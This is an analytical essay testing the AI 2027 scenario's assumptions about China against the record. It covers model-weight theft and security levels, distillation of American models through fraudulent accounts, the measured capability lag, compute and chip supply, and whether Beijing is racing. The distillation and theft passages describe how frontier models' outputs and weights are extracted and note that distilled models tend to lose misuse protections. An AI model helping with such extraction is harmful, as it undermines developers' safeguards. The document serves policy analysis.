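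The second reason is weak on its own, because a two-month lag in late 2027 covers years of research at human speed. In September, Agent-4 gives OpenBrain a research multiplier of about 50. If DeepCent's multiplier rises smoothly from 10 in August to 200 in December, it would be about 21 in September. Stealing Agent-4 could therefore more than double DeepCent's pace, a proportional gain at least as large as the one Agent-2 offered.

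A stolen model is worth much less if the theft is slow. According to a note in *AI 2027*, new limits mean that another theft like the first would take more than three months. By the time China had the whole file, DeepCent would probably have built something as good. The limits might not hold against a larger operation, but in the scenario American intelligence agencies are confident they would see one coming.

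This defence works only while AI progress is extremely fast. *AI 2027* allows that events after 2026 could unfold five times more slowly than it depicts. DeepCent's two-month lag would then be about ten months, and a model that took three months to steal would still be about seven months ahead of anything DeepCent had. A slower intelligence explosion would give OpenBrain more time to improve its security, but China would have more reason to attempt another theft until OpenBrain did so.

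### Security and theft in 2025 and 2026

Developers publish little about how well they could resist an attack by a state, partly because the details would help attackers. The security researcher Lisa Thiergart, in an undated talk called *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that no developer had said so publicly. Her estimate roughly matches the path Dean gives OpenBrain.

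According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers promise to protect their weights against more capable thieves as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protection for weights that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Level 3 is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.

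Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further by requiring the company's security to cover insiders, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that it recommends the whole industry guard against insiders, including even the chief executive. The policy also refers to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). Outsiders can't tell from companies' statements of intent whether a determined state would fail to steal a model.

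There is more agreement that nobody has reached SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to get there. One group drafting a standard for SL5 aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and warns that developers have to start on buildings and hardware now because they can't add them at short notice. OpenBrain's December 2027 date looks early by comparison, unless AI speeds up security work as much as the scenario assumes.

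Known thefts and leaks show that even wealthy technology companies lose valuable secrets. Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that became public in 2010, compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND described neither leak as a state operation against a guarded model, so the two leaks are weak precedents for the theft of Agent-2.

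A closer precedent for the theft of secrets is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI datacentres while he had ties to Chinese technology companies. The case supports the view that insiders are a serious risk, but the documents did not include the weights of a frontier model.

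Accusations became more frequent in 2026. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The agencies were objecting to distillation, not stolen weights, and China rejected the accusation. On the same day, Google's threat intelligence group reported that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code. Google's report is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

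None of these cases involved a state stealing a leading model's weights, but a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that no state has done so. RAND notes that operations by the most capable attackers often go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority never become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 10% chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing of none should lower the 30% estimate only to about 28%. If the chance of a theft being public by now were 50%, the estimate should fall to about 18%.

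## How far can a rival catch up by imitation?

A rival that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. This requires no spying and uses less compute than developing the same skills from scratch. One American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. Several researchers who train models think its effect is much smaller.

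### From answers to a trained student

The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. A developer writes prompts, such as programming tasks or exam questions, and collects the teacher's answers. It then throws out the bad ones, for example by using software to check whether a program runs or another model to grade an essay. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, which makes the student more likely to answer similar prompts in the same way.

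*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a small case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil its own R1 into smaller models.

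In the original, stricter sense of distillation, a student model copies the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies don't show these probabilities to customers. An outsider therefore has to learn from the finished text. Many companies also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, and Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that answers without it are very hard to train on.

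### What the student learns

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that early attempts at imitation improved a model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble telling the imitations from the originals.

Reasoning has since proved to transfer well, at least to student models that are not too small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with the student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

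| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. The smallest student does little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models often do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are also unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against misuse.

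Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning contributes more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the version distilled from R1 did significantly better on every benchmark. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave 7-billion-parameter models many attempts at each problem. Distillation let a model solve problems that its base model could not, while reinforcement learning only made it better at finding solutions that the base model could already find.

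Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues instead that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterward. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other developers' models. He points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly.

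These results conflict less than they appear to. Both experiments used small students and a much stronger teacher, and copying should help most in that situation. The teacher, R1, had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer close to the frontier has few stronger models to copy, so it has to do more of that training itself. The R1 paper likewise concludes that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

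The student's developer still needs compute, because reinforcement learning works by correcting the student's own attempts. Lambert says that generating these attempts uses most of the compute and that another model's answers can't replace them. The developer also needs a capable base model, a large supply of tasks and a reliable way to score the results.

Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that distillation makes a developer's compute several times as effective. But in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation tripled the effectiveness of a follower's compute, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to roughly threefold.

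### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* recounts. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that the attempts were continuing, according to Defense One (2026). That month Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, software tool use and reasoning through long tasks.

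Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, since a comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. It contained less than a fifth as many examples as DeepSeek used to train other models on R1's outputs.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The American think tank SCSP, which collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, cautions that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own servers, but it can't observe how much they improved another company's model.

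On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, does not mean that the government directed them.

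The advisory also disputes the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Paying for the teacher model's answers would probably add little to the total. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek saved more by not having to develop the teacher model. A training cost also omits failed experiments, and Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

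A Reuters report of November 2026 adds evidence from the Chinese side. Reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. Government policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. The review is stronger evidence that distillation is common than of how China's best models were built, because its examples mostly involve small student models and older teacher models.

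The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish how much distillation contributes to a leading model. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for training on its answers to have affected K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected Fable's answers but gained little from them.

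Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which favours a firm response to distillation, concedes that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own progress. There is therefore much stronger public evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale than that they depend on doing so.

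### Breach of contract, theft or ordinary practice

It is ordinary practice for a company to distil its own model, or one whose licence permits it. A customer who accepts a company's terms and then uses its model's answers to train a competitor may be breaking a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict such training, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict it unless the company gives permission. It is less clear how these terms apply to a university experiment like the one in Shanghai, which may be intended as research rather than competition.

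According to Reuters, distillation is not illegal in itself, but American officials warned Chinese regulators in July that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting in cases of real theft, but made no concrete commitments. A House committee had already advanced a bill in April that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

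China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory within a day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide. It also objected to "unfair terms" in American user agreements, such as broad geographical restrictions, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry denied "industrial-scale" distillation but defended the technique in general, so its statement leaves unclear how much distillation Chinese companies do.

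CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that the ministry had also countered in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In at least one clear case, the American developer Thinking Machines used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, whereas using Claude's or GPT's answers in the same way would have been prohibited. The case confirms that American developers learn from Chinese models too, but it does not refute the charge that Chinese companies broke the terms they had accepted.

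China's complaint about a double standard in enforcement is stronger. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried about the same terms in 2022 and 2023, and that nobody took action against the smaller ones. The American side replies that deception and scale make the Chinese campaigns different.

### Published research, open models and falling costs

A follower can also learn from published research, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before the full method was public. The team's version scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Similarly, several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

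Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, save a follower even more work. The follower can start from a capable base model, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen, or use an open model as the teacher. Lambert finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that open models may be easier to learn from. If so, a Chinese developer that lost access to Claude and GPT could partly replace them with models published in China.

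Epoch AI collects several comparisons that suggest how much cheaper it is to follow than to lead. They measure different things, and the estimated savings range from about half to well over 99%.

| Comparison | Estimated saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Academic copy and AlphaFold 2 | About half the training compute | The copy is less accurate |
| DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 | About ten times less training compute | The figure for o1 is speculative |
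| Olmo 3 and similar open models | Six times fewer training tokens | Includes gains from other methods |
| R1's students on GPQA | Several times less pre-training compute | One benchmark |
| R1's students on MATH | Hundreds of times less pre-training compute, or more | One benchmark |

Even without copying a particular model, a follower benefits as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of capability. If the compute needed keeps halving about every eight months, the historical rate in the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 27 months, since a tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings. If the developer's compute also doubled every year, it would need about 16 months.

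The result depends heavily on the halving time. For a rival with constant compute, the 27 months would become 13 if the compute needed halved every four months, or 40 if it halved every twelve. The eight-month figure also comes from a period that mostly predates the current methods of training reasoning models.

On common benchmarks, Chinese models have recently been well under a year behind US models. If a tenfold compute gap is realistic, general algorithmic progress at the historical rate can't fully explain why the lag is so short. Distillation and tuning models to the benchmarks could each explain part of it. The gap in training compute for individual models may also be smaller than the gap in total spending.

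More efficient algorithms and published research don't close the compute gap if the leader uses them too. Epoch AI stresses that a technique that doubles both developers' efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Distillation favours the follower more, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

### Close behind, or past the leader?

A student model can outperform its teacher in some areas. Suppose the teacher solves a hard programming problem in 30% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts then have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A developer who keeps only the correct solutions gets training data that is better than the teacher's typical answer. A student trained on that data could come to solve more than 30% of such problems, though not necessarily 97%. This works only where someone can check the answers reliably.

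Lambert rejects the claim that Chinese models could never pass American ones by distillation, though he thinks this is unlikely to happen. He points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. But this is weaker evidence about rivals than it seems, because Anthropic owned both models and could combine distillation with its own data, research and compute, whereas an outside rival can get only Claude's answers.

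To pass the leader in every area, a follower would have to discover something the leader doesn't know. Epoch AI argues that a developer can move past the frontier only through its own innovations, and sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster. Experiments need chips, and richer companies can pay for more of the best researchers. But a follower that catches up cheaply needs a smaller discovery to get ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

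### When the best model stays inside the company

Distillation works only on models whose answers a rival can obtain. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best models internally before the public knows what they can do, so DeepCent can't distil them. DeepCent can distil a weaker model if OpenBrain sells one, but OpenBrain will already have better models.

The same delay in copying a model leaves a rival further behind as AI speeds up research. Suppose a leader starts selling a model two months after finishing it, and a rival needs another month to collect the model's answers and train on them. In those three months, the leader does 4.5 months' worth of human research at OpenBrain's early 2026 multiplier of 1.5, but 75 months' worth at its August 2027 multiplier of 25.

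Real companies earn money by selling access to their models, which gives them a strong reason not to keep those models internal. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon risk giving up that revenue. As a compromise, the September advisory suggests that companies limit or subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that some ordinary customers would then get worse answers without knowing it.

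How much China would slow down if it lost all access to American models is uncertain. Beren expects no massive effect, because Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies already do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies. If they are right, the limits on access in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 would add only modestly to the American lead, and most of the effect would have to come from limits on chips. Limits on access would matter much more if the official who spoke to Reuters is right.

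None of this protects OpenBrain against theft. Once DeepCent has stolen Agent-2's weights, it could also distil the model into a smaller one better suited to its weaker chips, using the full output probabilities and hidden reasoning that paying customers never see.

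## Do the scenarios' assumptions about China fit the record?

*AI 2027* assumes that DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and that Beijing commits the country to catching up at about the same time. It also assumes that Chinese companies have about a seventh as much compute as American ones by August 2027. The six-month gap agrees well with the record to December 2026. However, the scenario probably gives China about twice the compute it really has, and there is no public sign that Beijing has merged its developers or gathered their chips in one place.

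### How to measure a lag

The usual measure of China's lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier date when an American model first scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to open-weight models, using an index that combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best American model in June scored 60, and Z.ai could take more or less than 3.4 months to reach that score.

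American developers release a new leading model only every few months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing the Chinese model with the American model just above it understates the lag, while comparing it with the one just below overstates the lag. Instead, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

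Estimates of China's lag can differ by months depending on which US model is used for comparison. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives 151.6 to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. That score falls between those of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line between the two US models' scores gives a lag of about seven months.

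Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers about nine months of progress. Some of the error probably affects American models in the same way and cancels out, but a difference of a month or two between published lags still means little.

### Four months or seven

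In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this gap doesn't directly measure China's lag, because the comparison includes American open-weight models and leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published a comparison of AI models' hacking skills. On short, narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, which require a longer attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The seven-month lag may be more relevant to *AI 2027*, because long tasks are closer to the research that AI carries out with little supervision in that scenario.

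The newest measurements are also among the longer ones. They include two from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on risks from AI.

| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
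| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The later figures come from different tests, so they don't show that China is falling further behind. AISI found the lag shrinking on its own tasks, where earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

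Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a measured lag of four months could be seven or eight. This correction may be somewhat too large, because private testers often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

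A small difference in scores can also hide a long lag. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 states that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5, although more than eight months separate them. Stanford also finds that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI's finding is probably the better guide to overall ability, because an index that combines many tests is less likely to rank a model first for doing well on a few of them.

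Even Epoch AI's four-month figure can understate the distance to the leader. The same analysis put the average gap at 8 points, which is about seven months of American progress at 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because the four-month figure measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, while the 8-point figure compares the open model with the best closed model of the day. A large jump by the leader therefore widens the gap in points without changing the gap in months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, drew a similar distinction when it judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

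### Models that nobody outside can test

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, whereas *AI 2027* is about the best models that OpenBrain and DeepCent have internally. The internal lag equals the public lag plus the time the leader holds back a finished model, minus the time the follower does. For example, if the public lag is six months, and the American company holds back its model for three months and the Chinese company for one, the internal lag is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months.

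How long US and Chinese developers wait before releasing a model is not public, and both waits can change. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most outsiders could not compare it with a Chinese model. Chinese developers have usually released their best models openly, which suggests they don't wait long, but Anthropic writes that they now seem to be keeping their best ones proprietary. If so, comparisons based on open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is.

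The six-month lag in *AI 2027* already includes a guess about models that OpenAI had not released. If the public lag in mid-2026 was four to seven months, and American companies held back their models a little longer than Chinese ones did, the true lag was probably five to nine months. *AI 2027* may therefore have placed China slightly too close, but this error would change little in the scenario once China has stolen Agent-2.

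The measurements support the scenario's starting point much better than the two-month lag it describes later. By August 2027 the scenario depends on models that OpenBrain has not released and on how much they speed up research. A six-month lag between public models would then be compatible with almost any gap between the internal ones.

### What the compute ratios count

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 7 to 1 to about 50 to 1, and much of the spread comes from counting different things.

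| Source | Ratio | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 7 to 1 | AI compute of each country's companies in August 2027, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use |
| Anthropic | About 11 to 1 | A forecast of the compute each country will have access to if the US strengthens its controls |
| 80,000 Hours | About 16 to 1 | AI compute each country has in December 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | About 50 to 1 | AI compute each country manufactures |

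China makes about a fiftieth of what the United States makes but has about a sixteenth of what the United States has, which shows how much it depends on foreign chips. The second figure probably includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since 80,000 Hours treats renting as their largest source of American chips.

Anthropic's figure of 11 is harder to reconcile with the others. It is a forecast that assumes stronger controls, which should increase the American advantage, yet it is lower than the estimate for today. The study that Anthropic cites must therefore count chips differently, or assume that China gets many more of them from elsewhere, so the difference between the two ratios doesn't measure what stronger controls would achieve.

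*AI 2027* gives American companies 70% of the world's compute and China 10%. Assuming the same American share, a US-to-China ratio of 16 to 1 would leave China with 4.4%, and a ratio of 11 to 1 would leave it with 6.4%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, so the scenario probably gives China about twice its actual share.

This error matters more than an error in the starting lag. If all of China's compute were 4.4% of the world's total and DeepCent had nearly all of it, OpenBrain would have about 4.5 times as much compute as DeepCent, instead of twice as much. DeepCent could still steal and run Agent-2, but it could test far fewer of the ideas its copies produced, and it would probably be more than two months behind by October 2027.

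China lags the US by less than its shortage of chips would suggest. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that compute alone should put China about 13 months behind, twice the measured lag. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes the difference to distillation, which it considers as useful to Chinese developers as having four times as many chips. If the 13 months reflects a sixteenfold gap in compute, a fourfold gain would halve the lag, because 4 × 4 = 16, and so explain the whole difference of six and a half months. That would leave no role for better engineering or talent, which people close to Chinese developers also credit, so the estimate for distillation is probably too high.

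Distillation helps much less once the leader keeps its best models internal, as OpenBrain does in 2027. If China has roughly the lag that AI 2027 assumes but fewer chips, it could therefore keep pace through 2026 and then fall behind faster than DeepCent does.

### Where China's chips come from

China's own factories supply fewer chips than *AI 2027* expected. In the scenario, Huawei accounts for more than half of what China adds in the year to mid-2026. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. An analysis of company plans, cited by Anthropic, puts the total computing performance of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's.

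The main obstacles to China making more AI chips are chipmaking machines and memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need a very fast kind of memory that China can't make in large quantities, and the US has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. For the rest it relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes. The forum critic who expected Huawei's systems to rival Nvidia's within one to three years could still be right about the quality of a single system, but China's greater problem is making enough of them.

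Licensed sales have developed in a way the scenario did not predict. Washington began its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them several times. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. In January 2026 Washington reversed course and approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

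Chinese companies instead bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards fall just below the export limits. Each is much weaker than a top AI chip, so the total can't be compared directly with the scenario's 250,000 legally imported H100-equivalents.

Chip smuggling happens, but its scale is hard to estimate. One network, which replaced Nvidia's labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand, moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or a little over 1% of the 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in *AI 2027*. Reaching the scenario's number would take dozens of networks this size, most of them undiscovered.

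Enforcement can have a large effect. When the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of this trade may have moved to other countries, but the fall suggests that smugglers depended on a few routes.

Chinese companies get more compute from renting chips than from smuggling them. American rules stop Nvidia from selling them its best chips but don't stop them from renting the same chips in another country. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, though most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented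 about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

Rented chips would be of limited use to the national project in *AI 2027*. China can't move them to a guarded site like Tianwan, and a foreign government could cut off access to them during a crisis. A model trained in Malaysia would also sit on servers that the Chinese government doesn't control, where it would be easier to steal. If China rents much of its additional compute, centralisation would either leave out a large part of that compute or require China to replace it first.

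Anthropic and Triolo also disagree about whether export controls work. Anthropic calls them highly successful and quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying the restricted chips as "huge, really huge". Triolo argues that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China, and blocked cooperation on safety. The figures for Huawei's output and memory suggest that China has not managed to replace American chips, which supports Anthropic on that narrower point. They don't show whether slowing China's progress was worth the economic and diplomatic harm.

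### Has Beijing committed to a race?

*AI 2027* describes China nationalising its AI industry and concentrating it at a central site. Outsiders could eventually notice both, but by December 2026 there was no public sign of either. 80,000 Hours describes an industry of large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and smaller ones, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. These companies still compete for customers. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so lack of money would give them one reason to welcome a state project.

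A secret project of that size is possible but would be hard to hide, because many of the best researchers would disappear from their companies and the companies' models would stop competing with one another. A smaller military or intelligence programme would be much easier to hide, but it would not have most of China's compute.

The best-known part of Chinese AI policy concerns the technology's use. The AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, and Beijing also emphasises "embodied intelligence", or AI in robots and other machines. A government can want this and still race for the frontier. But in *AI 2027* the leadership turns most of the country's chips over to research, while putting AI into every industry requires a great many chips to serve users.

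Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, and to military strategists who see AI as a way to overtake the American armed forces. China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled developers near the frontier. These facts show that Beijing wants powerful AI and is willing to pay for it. They are weaker evidence that the government expects superintelligence soon or wants to build it first, because one that wanted better factories, weapons and surveillance would fund the same things.

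The decision on the H200 is evidence against the scenario's assumption that China's leaders think a few years of AI research will determine the balance of power. Leaders who believed that would have a strong reason to take every chip they could get, but China's leaders put the long-term growth of their own chip industry first. A supporter of the racing view could reply that a country preparing for a long contest should not depend on chips its rival can cut off. That strategy makes sense if the contest continues into the 2030s, but it would be a poor choice if China's leaders expected the race to end in 2027.

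*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The paper also finds none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, which would be strange in an arms race, though less so for companies that want customers and influence abroad.

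The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further. He writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat because they profit from it. Rendall and colleagues compare these actors with interest groups in earlier arms races that had inside information and stood to gain from a competitive policy.

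American behaviour gives some support to this suspicion. David Sacks, formerly in charge of AI at the White House, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted, but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called China "just nanoseconds behind" while arguing for more sales to China. Rendall and colleagues add that the approval of the H200 suggests the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

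But people's motives for telling the story don't determine whether it is true. A chip company or an AI developer could profit from a real threat, and Chinese leaders could have ambitions they don't discuss in public. The critics' best evidence is what Beijing has done with its companies and chips. So far, those actions fit a government that wants to stay close to the frontier and use AI widely, not one that mobilises suddenly as in *AI 2027*.

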